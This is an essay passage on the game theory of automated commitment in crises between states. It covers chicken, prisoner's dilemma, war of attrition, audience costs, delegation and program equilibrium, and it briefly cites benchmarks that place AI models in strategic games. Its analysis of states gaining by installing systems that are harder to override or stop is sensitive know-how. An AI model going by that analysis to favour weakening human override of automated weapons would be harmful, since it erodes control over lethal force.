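| 100% | 0 | 0.30 | 100% |

Chicken therefore becomes a prisoner's dilemma when states give up little by trying to commit and the commitment may fail, but the game is chicken again if commitments never fail. When both states try, each loses 0.3*q*² plus the payoff it gives up by trying. The prisoner's dilemma is worst when that payoff is very small and commitments are nearly but not quite certain to bind.

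Automation may well make it cheaper for a government to commit itself to holding firm. A government that binds itself by stationing a division on a border pays for the division every year. Changing the settings of a system it already owns could cost far less. At that lower cost, two rivals that would otherwise not have committed could both do so.

Making the rules bind every time would not necessarily reduce the chance of war. At a cost of 0.02, with rules that bind 90 per cent of the time, both states commit and the chance of war is 81 per cent. With rules that always bind, the states could avoid war by settling on an equilibrium where only one commits, but the rules don't determine which state has to give way. If both states chose at random instead, each would commit 93 per cent of the time and the chance of war would be 87 per cent.

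### When neither side knows the other's costs

Governments rarely know how damaging a commitment would be to a rival that made it, since part of the damage is condemnation abroad or trouble at home. Baliga and Sjöström show that enough uncertainty about this damage leaves only one equilibrium, in which a state tries to commit if the damage to itself would be below a certain level.

In the example, suppose every cost from 0 to 0.3 is equally likely. A state then tries to commit if its cost is below 0.12, which happens 40 per cent of the time, and the chance of war is 4 per cent. Averaged over all possible costs, each state gets about 0.46, still less than 0.5. But a state with a cost below 0.06 can expect more than 0.5, so a government that finds commitment easy may sincerely believe that the practice serves it well.

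Here too, a more destructive war makes a challenge more tempting. If the loss from fighting rises from 0.3 to 0.4, each state attempts a challenge half the time, and the chance of war rises to about 6 per cent.

### Whether a bigger demand makes the rival stiffen

All these results assume that the chance a commitment binds doesn't depend on how much a state demands. Dutta thinks this assumption leads to the pessimistic conclusion. If a person can always back down by accepting some loss, a bigger demand makes backing down less attractive to the opponent. The opponent is then more likely to stand firm, which makes the bigger demand less profitable.

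Dutta has in mind disputes where the losses from retreating become public before anyone has to decide. In India, the campaigner Anna Hazare and the government made incompatible demands over an anti-corruption bill, and at first neither could be sure which way public opinion would go. Huge rallies then showed how much credibility Hazare would lose by giving in, and the government backed down.

In Dutta's model, each side's penalty for retreating can take any value in a range, and both sides observe the penalties almost exactly. If the penalties are identical, the two sides always agree. If the penalties are independent and large ones are likely enough, the sides also agree, and an even split is one possible result. But if each penalty can only be either zero or greater than the value of the whole prize, equilibria with disagreement always exist.

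Which version fits an automated rule depends on how the rule might fail to bind. If the link to a submarine is severed, leaders either regain control or they don't, however much territory their government has claimed. This is close to Dutta's all-or-nothing case and to the fixed *q* of the war model. A leader who has an override but fears humiliation is more like the Indian government, and will use the override more readily when the rival asks for little. Dutta's objection is therefore stronger against political commitments than against physical ones. But even physical failures may depend somewhat on the demand, if a government tries harder to regain control when a war would do it more harm.

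*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models bargainers who announce demands and face a larger penalty for conceding the further they have to retreat. If neither concedes, they start again with new demands. A demand that would force an opponent to retreat too far ensures that the opponent will stand firm. If the bargainers know each other well enough to drop any plan they would both like to change, they agree at once. In some other equilibria, they begin with extreme demands that soften over time.

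That is encouraging for disputes in which a deadlock only wastes time. It helps less when two states' military rules conflict, because a war may leave no later round in which either state can demand less.

### Short, weak and shared commitments

A commitment that soon expires may do no harm. In Miettinen and Perea's model, two people take turns making offers. Before each offer, both can commit themselves to a minimum share, and the commitments lapse at the end of the round. They always agree immediately, because the fixed order of offers means that only one of them wants to commit. The person making the offer has no reason to pay for a commitment, while the person receiving it commits to the largest share that the other would rather grant than wait. If there is only one round and both get nothing without a deal, the receiver takes almost everything.

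States in a crisis have no such timetable. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, find that when commitments fade at unpredictable moments, the result is instead a war of attrition, in which negotiators begin with incompatible commitments and wait for one of them to decay.

Very weak commitments also do little damage. In Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, people can still try to bind themselves, but as their power to do so approaches zero, the results approach the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for an efficient division. The war model gives a similar result. If each state's commitment has a 10 per cent chance of binding, both bind and cause a war 1 per cent of the time, and each state loses on average only 0.003 plus the cost of trying.

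Johnson expects crises involving AI to resemble chicken with several players, and extra players make agreement harder to reach. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* studies groups whose members can declare that they will reject any proposal giving them less than a chosen share. If everyone has to consent, an inefficient equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only if the declarations are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough. Every equilibrium is efficient under majority rule, but that does not help states in a crisis, because they cannot outvote a government whose missiles will launch regardless.

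## The prisoner's dilemma: in the crisis itself or in the choice to automate

Two rival states can face a prisoner's dilemma when they decide whether to attack, or earlier, when they decide whether to automate. These two dilemmas are easy to confuse because in both, each side ends up wishing that neither had been aggressive. But if the crisis itself is a prisoner's dilemma, leaders reach the bad outcome even without machines, so an automated rule to attack does no further damage.

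### When leaders would attack anyway

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) gives AI language models a game of this kind. Each of two players can attack or do nothing. A player does best by attacking a passive rival, next best if neither attacks, worse if both attack, and worst of all if it stays passive while its rival attacks. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, one round looks like this:

| | State 2 does nothing | State 2 attacks |
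|---|---|---|
| State 1 does nothing | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| State 1 attacks | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Attacking is the dominant choice, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Leaders on both sides therefore attack, and each state gets 1. If one or both governments install a rule to attack whatever happens, each state still gets 1. Both would have preferred 3, but automation didn't cause the shortfall. The rule also brings no bargaining advantage, because the rival's best response is to attack with or without it.

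That game lasts for an unknown number of rounds and ends if either state attacks, which can change the baseline. Suppose a state gets 3 in every peaceful round and nothing after the game ends. If the chance of another round is always above one in four, a state does better by leaving a peaceful rival alone than by attacking it. Leaders who trusted each other could then keep the peace, but if both states installed rules to attack immediately, those rules would destroy it. However, a government would do worse by installing such a rule against a peaceful rival, so it would install one only out of fear or by mistake.

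### A test for the choice to automate

The choice to automate is a prisoner's dilemma if three conditions hold:

1. A state that automates alone does better than in the no-automation baseline.
2. A state whose rival automates does better by automating too.
3. Both states do worse when both automate than when neither does.

The firms with equal costs met all three. A rule to attack in the one-round game above meets none of them.

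The underlying crisis can be a different type of game, such as chicken. In chicken, rules that were binding only half the time met all three conditions, while rules that were always binding failed the second.

The choice to automate may be a real prisoner's dilemma for reasons unrelated to commitment. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, includes one about lethal autonomous weapons. If both sides accept verifiable limits, they keep rough military parity. If only one does, the other's swarms outmatch its piloted aircraft and dominate the region. The side that deploys the weapons gains because they make it stronger, and it would gain even if its leaders kept full control of them.

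### Public demands that hurt both negotiators

The political scientists Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar found a dilemma that does come from commitment. Their *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (2005) is about negotiators who announce before talks begin what they will obtain, and who suffer politically at home if they settle for less.

Two negotiators divide a prize worth 1 by taking turns to make offers. Before they start, each publicly demands a share. A negotiator who accepts less than that incurs a penalty of φ for each unit of the shortfall, so when φ is 1, settling for 0.1 less than the demand brings a penalty of 0.1. In this example the discount factor is 0.5, so a share is worth half as much if it comes a round later. Each negotiator is equally likely to make the first offer.

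If neither state has made a binding demand, whoever goes first takes two-thirds. The other accepts one-third, because taking two-thirds a round later would be worth no more to it. Before they know who will go first, each can expect 0.5.

Suppose that only negotiator 1 incurs a political cost for falling short of its demand, with φ equal to 1. Its best demand is 0.8. If negotiator 2 goes first and offers 0.6, negotiator 1 falls 0.2 short and is left with 0.4, which is what 0.8 a round later would be worth. If negotiator 1 goes first, negotiator 2 accepts 0.2, because the most it can hope for next round is 0.4, which is worth 0.2 now. On average, negotiator 1 gets 0.6 and negotiator 2 gets 0.3. The remaining 0.1 is the average political cost. A demand above 0.8 would leave negotiator 1 worse off, because it would then fall short even when making the first offer.

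If φ is 1 for both, each demands 4/7, or about 0.57. The first to make an offer gets that full amount. The other receives 0.43, loses 0.14 because this falls short of its demand, and is left with 0.29. Each can therefore expect about 0.43.

| | Negotiator 2 is not bound | Negotiator 2 is bound |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiator 1 is not bound | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.60 |
| Negotiator 1 is bound | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.43, 0.43 |

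All three conditions hold. The 0.30 figure applies if the bound negotiator, knowing that the other is not bound, raises its demand to 0.8. If it kept its demand at 0.57, the other would get about 0.40, still less than 0.43.

The negotiators in this model accept the first offer, without fighting or delay, but together they still lose about a seventh of the prize. This happens because their demands add up to 1.14 times the prize, so one of them has to get less than they demanded. Leventoğlu and Tarar see this as a reason to negotiate in secret.

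If φ is 4 for both, each gets about 0.39, and neither gets less than 0.375 however high φ goes. The loss is also smaller when delay does less harm. With a discount factor of 0.9 and φ back at 1, each demands only 0.51 and gets 0.49. States whose machines could exchange offers in seconds might therefore lose less this way than states relying on diplomats who need weeks, provided the machines were programmed with offers to make.

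Who bears the costs also matters. With equal costs, each country still receives half the prize on average, so the loss falls entirely on the negotiators. Their countries suffer only if punishing a leader also harms the country, perhaps by bringing down a government during a crisis. For an automated rule, φ would be the cost of overriding it, which falls mostly on the leader if it is embarrassment, but on the state if overriding the system means disabling part of the country's defences.

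### When one side still gains

Leventoğlu and Tarar find the dilemma only when the two negotiators have fairly similar costs. If φ is 1 for negotiator 1 but only 0.25 for negotiator 2, each still does better by making a demand, whatever the other does. When both make one, negotiator 1 gets about 0.55 and negotiator 2 gets 0.34. Without demands, each would get 0.5. Negotiator 1 is therefore better off when both make demands and has no reason to want secret talks, so the third condition fails.

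With a discount factor of 0.5, both negotiators lose if neither one's cost is more than twice the other's. If the gap is larger, the negotiator with the higher cost gains. So a state whose system is very hard to switch off could gain from mutual automation, while a rival whose leaders can easily override theirs loses.

Tough rules may also endanger the state that adopts them. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the race to build artificial superintelligence is so dangerous that it is better described as a trust dilemma (also called a stag hunt) than as a prisoner's dilemma. The bargaining example can become a trust dilemma in the same way. If the risk of being bound lowers a side's payoff by 0.11, a side that is bound alone gets 0.49, less than the 0.50 it gets if neither is bound. Against a bound rival, it gets 0.32 if it is also bound and 0.30 if it is not. Neither side would bind itself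 first, but each would do so if it expected the other to.

### Adding the option of war

In the 2005 model, the only alternative to agreeing is to wait. Tarar and Leventoğlu (2009), in *Public commitment in crisis bargaining*, model crises in which a state can also fight. A leader who has promised a large share may prefer war to a modest settlement, in which case the rival has to offer more to keep the peace.

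In a simplified version with a fixed penalty, two states dispute a prize worth 1, and war is worth 0.4 to each, as in an earlier example. Both therefore prefer peace as long as each receives between 0.4 and 0.6. A leader who accepts less than the promised share loses 0.3, but one who goes to war loses nothing extra. A leader who has promised 0.6 would get only 0.29 by accepting 0.59, and so would prefer war, which is worth 0.4.

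Without promises, the states have no reason for war, since each knows what the other will accept. Say they split the prize equally. If only one leader makes a promise, it will be for 0.6 of the prize, and the other state will settle for 0.4.

If both leaders can make promises at the same time, there are many equilibria. In the peaceful ones, the two promises add up to exactly 1, as with 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.6 and 0.4. Neither leader can then ask for more without causing a war. Promises of 0.5 and 0.5 leave both states as well off as they were without promises, and promises of 0.6 and 0.4 only shift territory from one state to the other.

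In other equilibria, both leaders promise at least 0.6 and the states go to war. Each gets 0.4, and a leader who promised less would get no more, because the other state would leave only 0.4. Tarar and Leventoğlu conclude that war can result when both sides use public commitments as leverage, even if neither is mistaken about the other.

If leaders can only promise 0.6 or promise nothing, the first and third conditions hold, but the second is a tie because a leader facing a rival's promise gets 0.4 whether or not they make their own. If the rival asked for only 0.59, yielding would be better and the game would be chicken. If the rival's promise might fail, making one's own would be better and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, as with the easy-to-make but unreliable commitments described earlier.

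### How a moderate commitment can prevent a war

States often don't know what their rivals will accept. In the working paper *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises*, Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008) considered a state that wants more territory and knows its own resolve. Its rival must make an offer without knowing how resolved that state is.

Suppose war is worth 0.5 to the first state if its resolve is high and 0.3 if it is low, and 0.3 to the state making the offer. That state thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival's resolve is high. An offer of 0.5 would guarantee peace and leave it 0.5. Only a rival with low resolve would accept 0.3, but that offer is worth 0.54 on average to the state making it, so the state offers 0.3 and accepts a 40 per cent risk of war.

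If the first state's leader publicly promises to obtain 0.4, whatever the state's resolve, the lowest offer that could succeed rises to 0.4. Gambling on that offer is worth only 0.48 to the other state, so it offers 0.5 instead, and there is no war. The other state learns nothing about the leader's resolve from the promise, which prevents war only by raising the lowest offer that could succeed. To show high resolve, a promise would have to be so large that no acceptable settlement remained, because a leader with low resolve would copy any smaller one.

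Tarar and Leventoğlu (2013), in *Limited Audience Costs in International Crises*, again found that this kind of leverage can reduce the risk of war. Audience costs are the penalties leaders face at home for backing down from a public threat. A moderately tough automated rule might have the same effect, but in the 2008 model only one side makes a promise.

Some evidence suggests that such penalties can help even when every country has them. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, estimated audience costs separately for each country. Raising one country's costs makes it start more disputes, since it expects to stand firm and force its opponent to back down. It also makes other countries less willing to start disputes with it. The second effect is larger in their data, so raising the costs in every country should make peace more likely.

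This is a serious objection to assuming that two commitments are always worse than none. It applies best to rules that make a state stand firm when challenged, and less well to rules that make a state issue the challenge. A more peaceful world is also not necessarily better for every state, since some may keep the peace by giving way.

### From a leader's promise to a machine

A public promise resembles an automated rule in that a leader makes it before the crisis, the rival has to know about it, and it raises the minimum the leader's side will accept. But a promise only adds a political penalty for backing down. *The Manhattan Trap* describes a public statement as a relatively weak commitment and questions whether any realistic commitment between states could outweigh a threat to a state's survival. According to Sawada and colleagues, researchers have found evidence that audience costs exist,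 but less evidence that they are usually large enough to bind a leader.

Schwartz and Horowitz point out that after a public nuclear threat, someone still has to decide to launch. An automated system can leave less to that decision, which strengthens the commitment but can also turn the prisoner's dilemma into chicken. In the 2005 example, two negotiators who each demanded 0.57 could still reach a deal because one of them could accept less and take a penalty for it. Two machines that rejected anything below 0.57 and could not be overridden would never reach a deal. A government that knew its rival had such a machine would do better to accept 0.43 than to install one too.

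The penalty for overriding an automated system can also be a misleading guide to how tightly the system binds a state. A leader who breaks a promise knows the likely consequences and accepts them, but the operators of a machine may not realise that they should intervene. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recounts that the operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. A state may therefore still be bound even if an override carries no penalty, and neither government can calculate in advance how tightly.

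Automation also lets a state commit itself in a way that is hard to do with a promise. Sawada and colleagues propose fixing in advance how a state will signal its resolve, while leaving its leaders free to fight or back down. An algorithm would assess how much the state values what is at stake and then take a visible, costly step, such as using up ammunition without hurting anyone.

Normally, a resolved state has to sacrifice enough on such a signal that an unresolved state would not copy it, about 0.32 in one example. If the algorithm decides whether the state signals, copying is impossible and the smallest available step, a sacrifice of 0.1, is enough. When high resolve is more likely than low, the expected sacrifice is even smaller if the algorithm takes the step only when resolve is low, so that doing nothing shows that the state will fight. The rival must be sure that nobody can tamper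 with the algorithm, because a government with low resolve would want to make itself look resolved.

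## War of attrition: when each machine is set to outlast the other

In some crises, two sides that both hold firm keep taking losses until one gives up, whereas in chicken they collide at once. Two navies might face each other in a strait without firing, each losing money every day, until one sails home and leaves the strait to the other. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, finds the same structure in strikes, political lobbying and contests between rival technical standards.

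Suppose the strait is worth 10 to each state, and each loses 1 for every day it stays. If one side quits on day 4, it ends with −4 and the other with 6. As before, the numbers are illustrative.

### How waiting uses up the prize

In the mixed equilibrium, each leader is indifferent between quitting now and waiting a little longer. Each day of waiting reduces a leader's payoff by 1, and the leader gains 10 if the rival quits, so the rival must quit at a rate of 1/10 a day. For a prize worth *V*, the rate is 1/*V*.

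Quitting immediately gives a payoff of zero, and waiting is worth no more, so each side's expected payoff is zero. With both sides quitting at a rate of 1/10 per day, the standoff lasts five days on average, and together they lose an average of 10 by waiting, which equals the value of the prize.

The game also has equilibria without waste. If State 1 is prepared to stay forever, State 2 does best to leave at once, and State 1 gets 10 without having to wait. As in chicken, the payoffs do not determine which state stays and which leaves.

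### Fixing the quitting time in advance

Suppose each government secretly programs its fleet to leave on a chosen day unless the rival leaves first. The game is the same as when leaders decide day by day, because leaders who decide day by day learn only that the rival is still there, and they can plan for that in advance. Myatt compares it to a sealed-bid auction in which the higher bidder wins and both pay the lower bid.

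A commitment has a different effect when the rival can see it. If State 1 visibly binds its fleet to stay for 12 days, State 2 would have to give up 12 to win a prize worth 10, so it leaves at once. But if State 1 commits to only eight days, State 2 can outlast it and still gain 2, while State 1 loses 8. A visible commitment to stay for less than ten days is therefore worse than no commitment.

If both states commit to staying 12 days before either sees the other's choice, each loses 12 by staying. Each has an even chance of getting the strait when both leave together, so each has an expected payoff of −7.

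### Machines that overvalue the prize

A government may prefer to give its machine a goal and have it calculate when to quit. Let State 1's machine act as if the prize were worth *v*₁, and State 2's as if it were worth *v*₂. In the mixed equilibrium, each machine quits at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between quitting and continuing, so machine 1 quits at rate 1/*v*₂ and machine 2 at rate 1/*v*₁.

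State 1 then wins with probability *v*₂/(*v*₁ + *v*₂), and the standoff lasts *v*₁*v*₂/(*v*₁ + *v*₂) days on average. Since the prize is really worth *V* to State 1, its expected payoff is

(*V* − *v*₁) × *v*₂ / (*v*₁ + *v*₂).

The table shows the payoffs when *V* is 10 and a tough machine is set to value the prize at 15. Leaders who act for themselves value it at 10.

| | State 2 relies on its leaders | State 2 installs a tough machine |
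|---|---|---|
| State 1 relies on its leaders | 0, 0 | 0, −2 |
| State 1 installs a tough machine | −2, 0 | −2.5, −2.5 |

A tougher machine does not help a state here, even when only that state automates. Its machine is set to keep waiting for a smaller chance of success, so the rival's leaders quit at a rate of only 1/15 a day, while the machine quits at 1/10. The state wins 40 per cent of the time, and the standoff lasts six days on average.

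By the same formula, a machine set to value the prize at only 5 would give its owner a payoff of about 3.3. If this were the right equilibrium, governments would compete to install machines set to value the prize as little as possible.

### Which equilibrium to expect

Few theorists believe the result that the stronger side quits faster. Myatt calls this equilibrium "quirky" for that reason, and cites Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson, who suggested in 1989 that the weaker side should concede immediately.

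If the rival always leaves at once, a side that threatens to wait forever never has to carry out the threat, so a weak side can make it as easily as a strong one. Theorists therefore add a small complication that makes the threat risky. In one of Myatt's versions, each side has a small chance of being unable to quit. In an automated standoff, this could happen if a machine jammed or lost contact with its commanders.

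In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) show how even a small chance that a bargainer is obstinate can decide who gives in. In their model, each of two bargainers may be an obstinate type who never accepts less than a fixed demand. Ordinary bargainers imitate the obstinate ones. The longer a bargainer holds out, the more likely it seems that they really are obstinate.

Both sides must become certain of the other's obstinacy at the same moment. If State 2 became certain first, its leaders would give up immediately. State 1's leaders would then refuse to quit just before that point, so they would no longer quit at the steady rate that keeps State 2 waiting. The side that would take longer to build a reputation for obstinacy makes up the difference by sometimes conceding at the start.

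The same reasoning works if daily costs replace the impatience in Abreu and Gul's model. Suppose State 1's machine values the prize at 15, State 2's leaders value it at 10, and each side has a 1 per cent chance of being unable to quit. State 2 then concedes immediately about 78 per cent of the time. If each side's chance is one in a million, State 2 concedes immediately 99 per cent of the time.

A state can also gain by making its own system harder to stop. Suppose both sides value the prize at 10, but State 1 has a 10 per cent chance of being unable to quit and State 2 has only a 1 per cent chance. State 2 now concedes at once 90 per cent of the time. If State 2 matches State 1, neither concedes at the start, and leaders who can still quit expect a payoff of zero, as they did when the chance was 1 per cent on each side. Each government had reason to install the less controllable system,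 but the only effect of both doing so is to raise the risk of an endless standoff, in which neither side can ever stop, from one in 10,000 to one in 100.

### How much leaders might save

Abreu and Gul also show when leaders might avoid the waste. Suppose two equally patient bargainers can each imitate only an obstinate type who demands 60 per cent of the prize. An ordinary bargainer then expects 40 per cent, and delay destroys at least 20 per cent of the value. If the demand is 80 per cent, delay destroys at least 60 per cent.

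If bargainers can choose from a wide range of demands and obstinacy is rare on both sides, they choose demands that are nearly compatible and settle quickly, so the waste almost disappears. Kambe (1999), in *Bargaining with Imperfect Commitment*, reaches a similar conclusion about bargainers who choose their own demands and may then become unable to back down. Leaders may therefore save most of the strait's value if they can divide it, but may save none if they can only win or lose it.

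### If the tougher side wins at once

Suppose next that the side with the tougher machine wins immediately, and that two equally tough machines play the mixed equilibrium. If leaders without machines would waste the whole prize, the choice to automate looks like this:

| | State 2 relies on its leaders | State 2 installs a tough machine |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 relies on its leaders | 0, 0 | 0, 10 |
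| State 1 installs a tough machine | 10, 0 | −2.5, −2.5 |

This is a form of chicken, except that the state that gives way loses nothing compared with the baseline.

In the mixed equilibrium, each state automates 80 per cent of the time and gets zero on average, the same as it would have got without machines. Both automate in 64 per cent of cases and get −2.5 each, but gains from the cases in which only one automates offset these losses.

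The result changes if leaders would have split the prize instead of wasting it, for a payoff of 5 each. Each state then automates two-thirds of the time and averages about 1.7. When each state knows what the prize is worth to the other, the option to automate lowers both expected payoffs only if leaders would have saved some of the prize. If leaders would have wasted it all, both states lose only when both happen to automate.

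### When leaders do not know each other's stakes

Leaders have something to save when each side's value for the strait is private. Suppose each government knows its own value, but knows only that the rival's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. In the symmetric equilibrium, governments that value the strait more wait longer. A government that values it at 5 waits less than a day, one that values it at 10 waits up to 3.9 days, and one that values it at 15 waits up to 12.7 days.

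The state that values the strait more therefore wins, and the standoff lasts 3.3 days on average. Averaged over all possible values, each state's expected payoff is 3.3 instead of zero. Waiting uses up half of what the strait is worth to the winner, but it also reveals which state values it more. In *Fight or Flight*, van Leeuwen, Offerman and van de Ven find a related benefit of waiting in a game where players can also attack. Under some conditions, weaker players flee before others fight, which reduces the number of battles.

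Private information does not determine which equilibrium will occur. *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition* (Nalebuff and Riley, 1985) shows that even rivals who look identical generally have a continuum of equilibria in which they behave differently. Myatt removes this ambiguity by assuming a small chance that a side is unable to quit. As that chance approaches zero, the side that looks weaker beforehand quits at once, even if it actually values the prize more.

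The outcome depends on which side is much more likely to place a very high value on the prize. If one state visibly installs a machine that multiplies its government's valuation by 1.5, the valuation it acts on can reach 30, while the rival's leaders value the strait at 20 at most. The rival then leaves at once, and the state with the machine gets a strait worth 10 to it on average. If both states install such machines, neither looks stronger, and the average standoff lengthens from 3.3 days to five.

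| | State 2 relies on its leaders | State 2 multiplies by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 relies on its leaders | 3.3, 3.3 | 0, 10 |
| State 1 multiplies by 1.5 | 10, 0 | 1.7, 1.7 |

The choice is now a prisoner's dilemma, and both states end up with half of what their leaders would have got. If the machines multiplied valuations by more than 2, mutual automation would give each state a negative payoff, and the game would be chicken again. A government that could choose any multiplier would want to set its own slightly above its rival's, so the states might not stop at 1.5.

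This depends heavily on the weaker-looking side quitting immediately. Myatt notes that if the chance that a side cannot quit is not negligible, the weaker-looking side quits quickly but not instantly, and two sides that look nearly equal still fight. A slight advantage in toughness may therefore win much less than the table suggests.

Myatt (2025), in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, adds that greater uncertainty about a player tends to make that player stronger. In the earlier paper's example with bell-shaped distributions, a side with a lower average valuation can still be the stronger one if its valuation is more uncertain, because a very high valuation is then more likely. A government might therefore gain by showing its machine is tough while leaving the exact setting vague. But its rival can do the same, and then neither gains an advantage.

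### When a machine cannot tell that it has won

In the version described so far, the winner's losses stop as soon as the loser quits. Myatt also describes a "silent" version, in which a side does not notice the other's exit and continues to its planned quitting time. Leys's submersible, which sank a cruiser because it had not received news of the ceasefire, had a similar problem.

Each side then bears the losses from its own planned stay, whether it wins or loses. Economists call this a first-price all-pay auction. Unlike in a lottery contest, the side that commits more is certain to win. When the prize is worth 10 to both states, each chooses a stay at random between zero and ten days, incurs losses of 5 on average and wins half the time, so its expected payoff is zero.

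Delegation can help both sides here. Konrad, Peters and Wärneryd (2004), in *Delegation in first-price all-pay auctions*, found that when two identical buyers hire agents to bid for them, they give the agents different incentives, and both buyers end up better off.

Suppose, for example, that a machine's value for the prize can be set no higher than 20. State 1 chooses 20 and State 2 chooses 5. State 2's machine then never stays more than five days, and three-quarters of the time it does not enter at all. State 1's machine therefore gains nothing by staying longer than five days. It wins seven times out of eight at an average cost of 2.5. State 1's average payoff is 6.25, and State 2's is about 0.6. Neither state can do better by changing only its own machine.

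Both states gain because one chose restraint, but they would still have to settle which one does so. If both set their machines at 20, each would lose 10 for an even chance of winning and end up with −5. If they could choose only 20 or 5 and randomized as in the mixed equilibrium, each would get 1.75 on average, still more than without machines. This makes the all-pay auction a poor basis for predicting mutual harm, unless leaders would have settled the dispute with smaller losses.

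### When backing down becomes harder every day

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models an international crisis as a political war of attrition. At every moment, each leader can escalate, back down or attack. The longer a leader waits before backing down, the greater the penalty at home. Fearon finds that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, and that the balance of military power has no direct effect once the crisis has begun.

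Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, keeps Fearon's game but adds leaders who will neither back down nor attack, whatever the stakes. Suppose the prize is worth 10, war is worth −5 to each side, and each leader has a 10 per cent chance of being this type. If the penalty for backing down grows by 2 a day for State 1 and by 1 a day for State 2, State 2 backs down immediately 85 per cent of the time. A flexible leader of State 1 has an expected payoff of 8.5, and the risk of war is 7 per cent.

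If the two penalties grow at the same rate and neither side yields at the start, flexible leaders on both sides expect a payoff of zero, and the chance of war is about 43 per cent. A state could gain a great deal, and make war less likely, if it alone installed an automated system that made retreat harder each day. If its rival installed the same system, the advantage would disappear and the chance of war would return to about 43 per cent.

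Doubling both penalties does not make either side's payoff worse in this model. Every outcome arrives in half the time, because the penalty for backing down becomes as bad as war twice as quickly. Any harm would have to come from something outside the model, such as leaders having less time to correct a mistake.

A faster-growing penalty can even favour the rival. In Özyurt's model, this happens when leaders who never back down are common enough relative to the value of the prize divided by the cost of war. With a 40 per cent chance of such a leader and a war worth −20, only the state with the faster-growing penalty, 2 a day, ever gives in at the start, and it does so 30 per cent of the time. To keep that state waiting, its rival has to quit at a faster rate, so if the rival hasn't quit, it soon looks as if its leader never will.

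Özyurt suggests this may be why leaders use public threats selectively. Before the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush openly threatened Saddam Hussein over Kuwait, but he and Bill Clinton both stayed vague about Bosnia. A higher penalty from the beginning always helps the state that has it, provided the penalty grows no faster than the rival's. A system that carries a heavy penalty for switching it off from the first minute is therefore a safer source of bargaining power than one that becomes harder to stop as the crisis goes on.

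## Ways out: conditional rules and agreements not to automate

Most of the automated rules considered so far were tough or soft regardless of what the rival had installed. A conditional rule's action depends on the rival's action or rule, and this can reverse some of the earlier results.

In the one-round game, two states can each attack or do nothing. Each gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do, while a state that attacks a passive rival gets 4 and leaves the rival with 0. Suppose State 1 visibly installs a rule to attack if State 2 attacks and otherwise to do nothing. State 2 now gets 1 by attacking and 3 by doing nothing, so its best response is to do nothing, and both states get 3. State 2 doesn't need a rule of its own, but it has to know about State 1's, and State 1's system has to survive an attack and detect it in time to respond.

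### Matching part of the rival's pressure

Conditional rules can also help when toughness comes in degrees. In the earlier illustration, a state that applied *x* units of pressure against a rival's *y* got 30*x* − *x*(*x* + *y*). Each state got 100 when leaders made the decisions and applied 10 units each, but only 72 when both states used tough automated systems. Each system still reduced its pressure by half a unit for every extra unit it faced, so the other government gained by pushing harder.

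Suppose a government instead installs a rule to apply 6 units plus a third of whatever the rival applies. A rival that applies *x* units now gets (24 − 4*x*/3)*x*, which is highest when *x* is 9. If the rival applies 12 units, the government applies 10 in return and the rival gets only 96. When both states install this rule, each applies 9 units and gets 108, more than their leaders would have achieved. If both install a rule to apply 2 units plus three-quarters of the rival's pressure, each gets 112. The most that two equal states can both get is 112.5.

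Polo and Tedeschi, in *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games*, explain that Fershtman and Judd's owners could not escape in this way because they could shift a manager's best-response line but not change its slope. If a contract can also reward or penalise the manager for the rival firm's profit, the owner controls the slope too. The rule that produces 9 units corresponds to docking a manager about $1.67 for every dollar the rival earns. Polo and Tedeschi conclude that the single harmful equilibrium of the 1987 model depends on strong restrictions on contracts.

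Polo and Tedeschi prove that, without those restrictions, owners with flexible enough contracts can end up at any outcome that gives each at least what it could secure against a hostile rival. Some of these outcomes are worse than the original trap. For example, if both states' rules start at about 24.5 units and fall by 0.8 for every unit the rival applies, each state applies 13.6 units and gets 37.

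Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) had reached a more hopeful result in *Observable Contracts*. They showed that when everyone knows the contracts, every Pareto optimal outcome can become the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with delegates. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. However, the owners still have to choose the pair of contracts that leaves the delegates no other way to play.

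### When conditions contradict each other

Rules that respond to actions can clash. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both promises. Two military systems ordered to apply one more unit of force than the other would have the same problem, and in practice they would escalate until something stopped them.

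Even rules that sound peaceful can leave the outcome undetermined. If two states in a prisoner's dilemma each commit to doing whatever the other does, they can follow their rules by both holding back or by both attacking. If one state commits to matching its rival and the rival commits to doing the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both rules.

One way around this is to make each side's rule depend on the other side's rule instead of the other side's action. Both rules are fixed before the crisis, so each system can look up the other's rule and work out a definite response.

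### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how this could work with software. Two people each write a program to play a game for them, and each program can read the other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, both people submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

With the payoffs above, two copies of the program detect that they match and cooperate, so each person gets 3. If one person submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the person who switched gets at most 1. Neither person gains by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium, even though the game lasts only one round and defecting would otherwise be the dominant choice.

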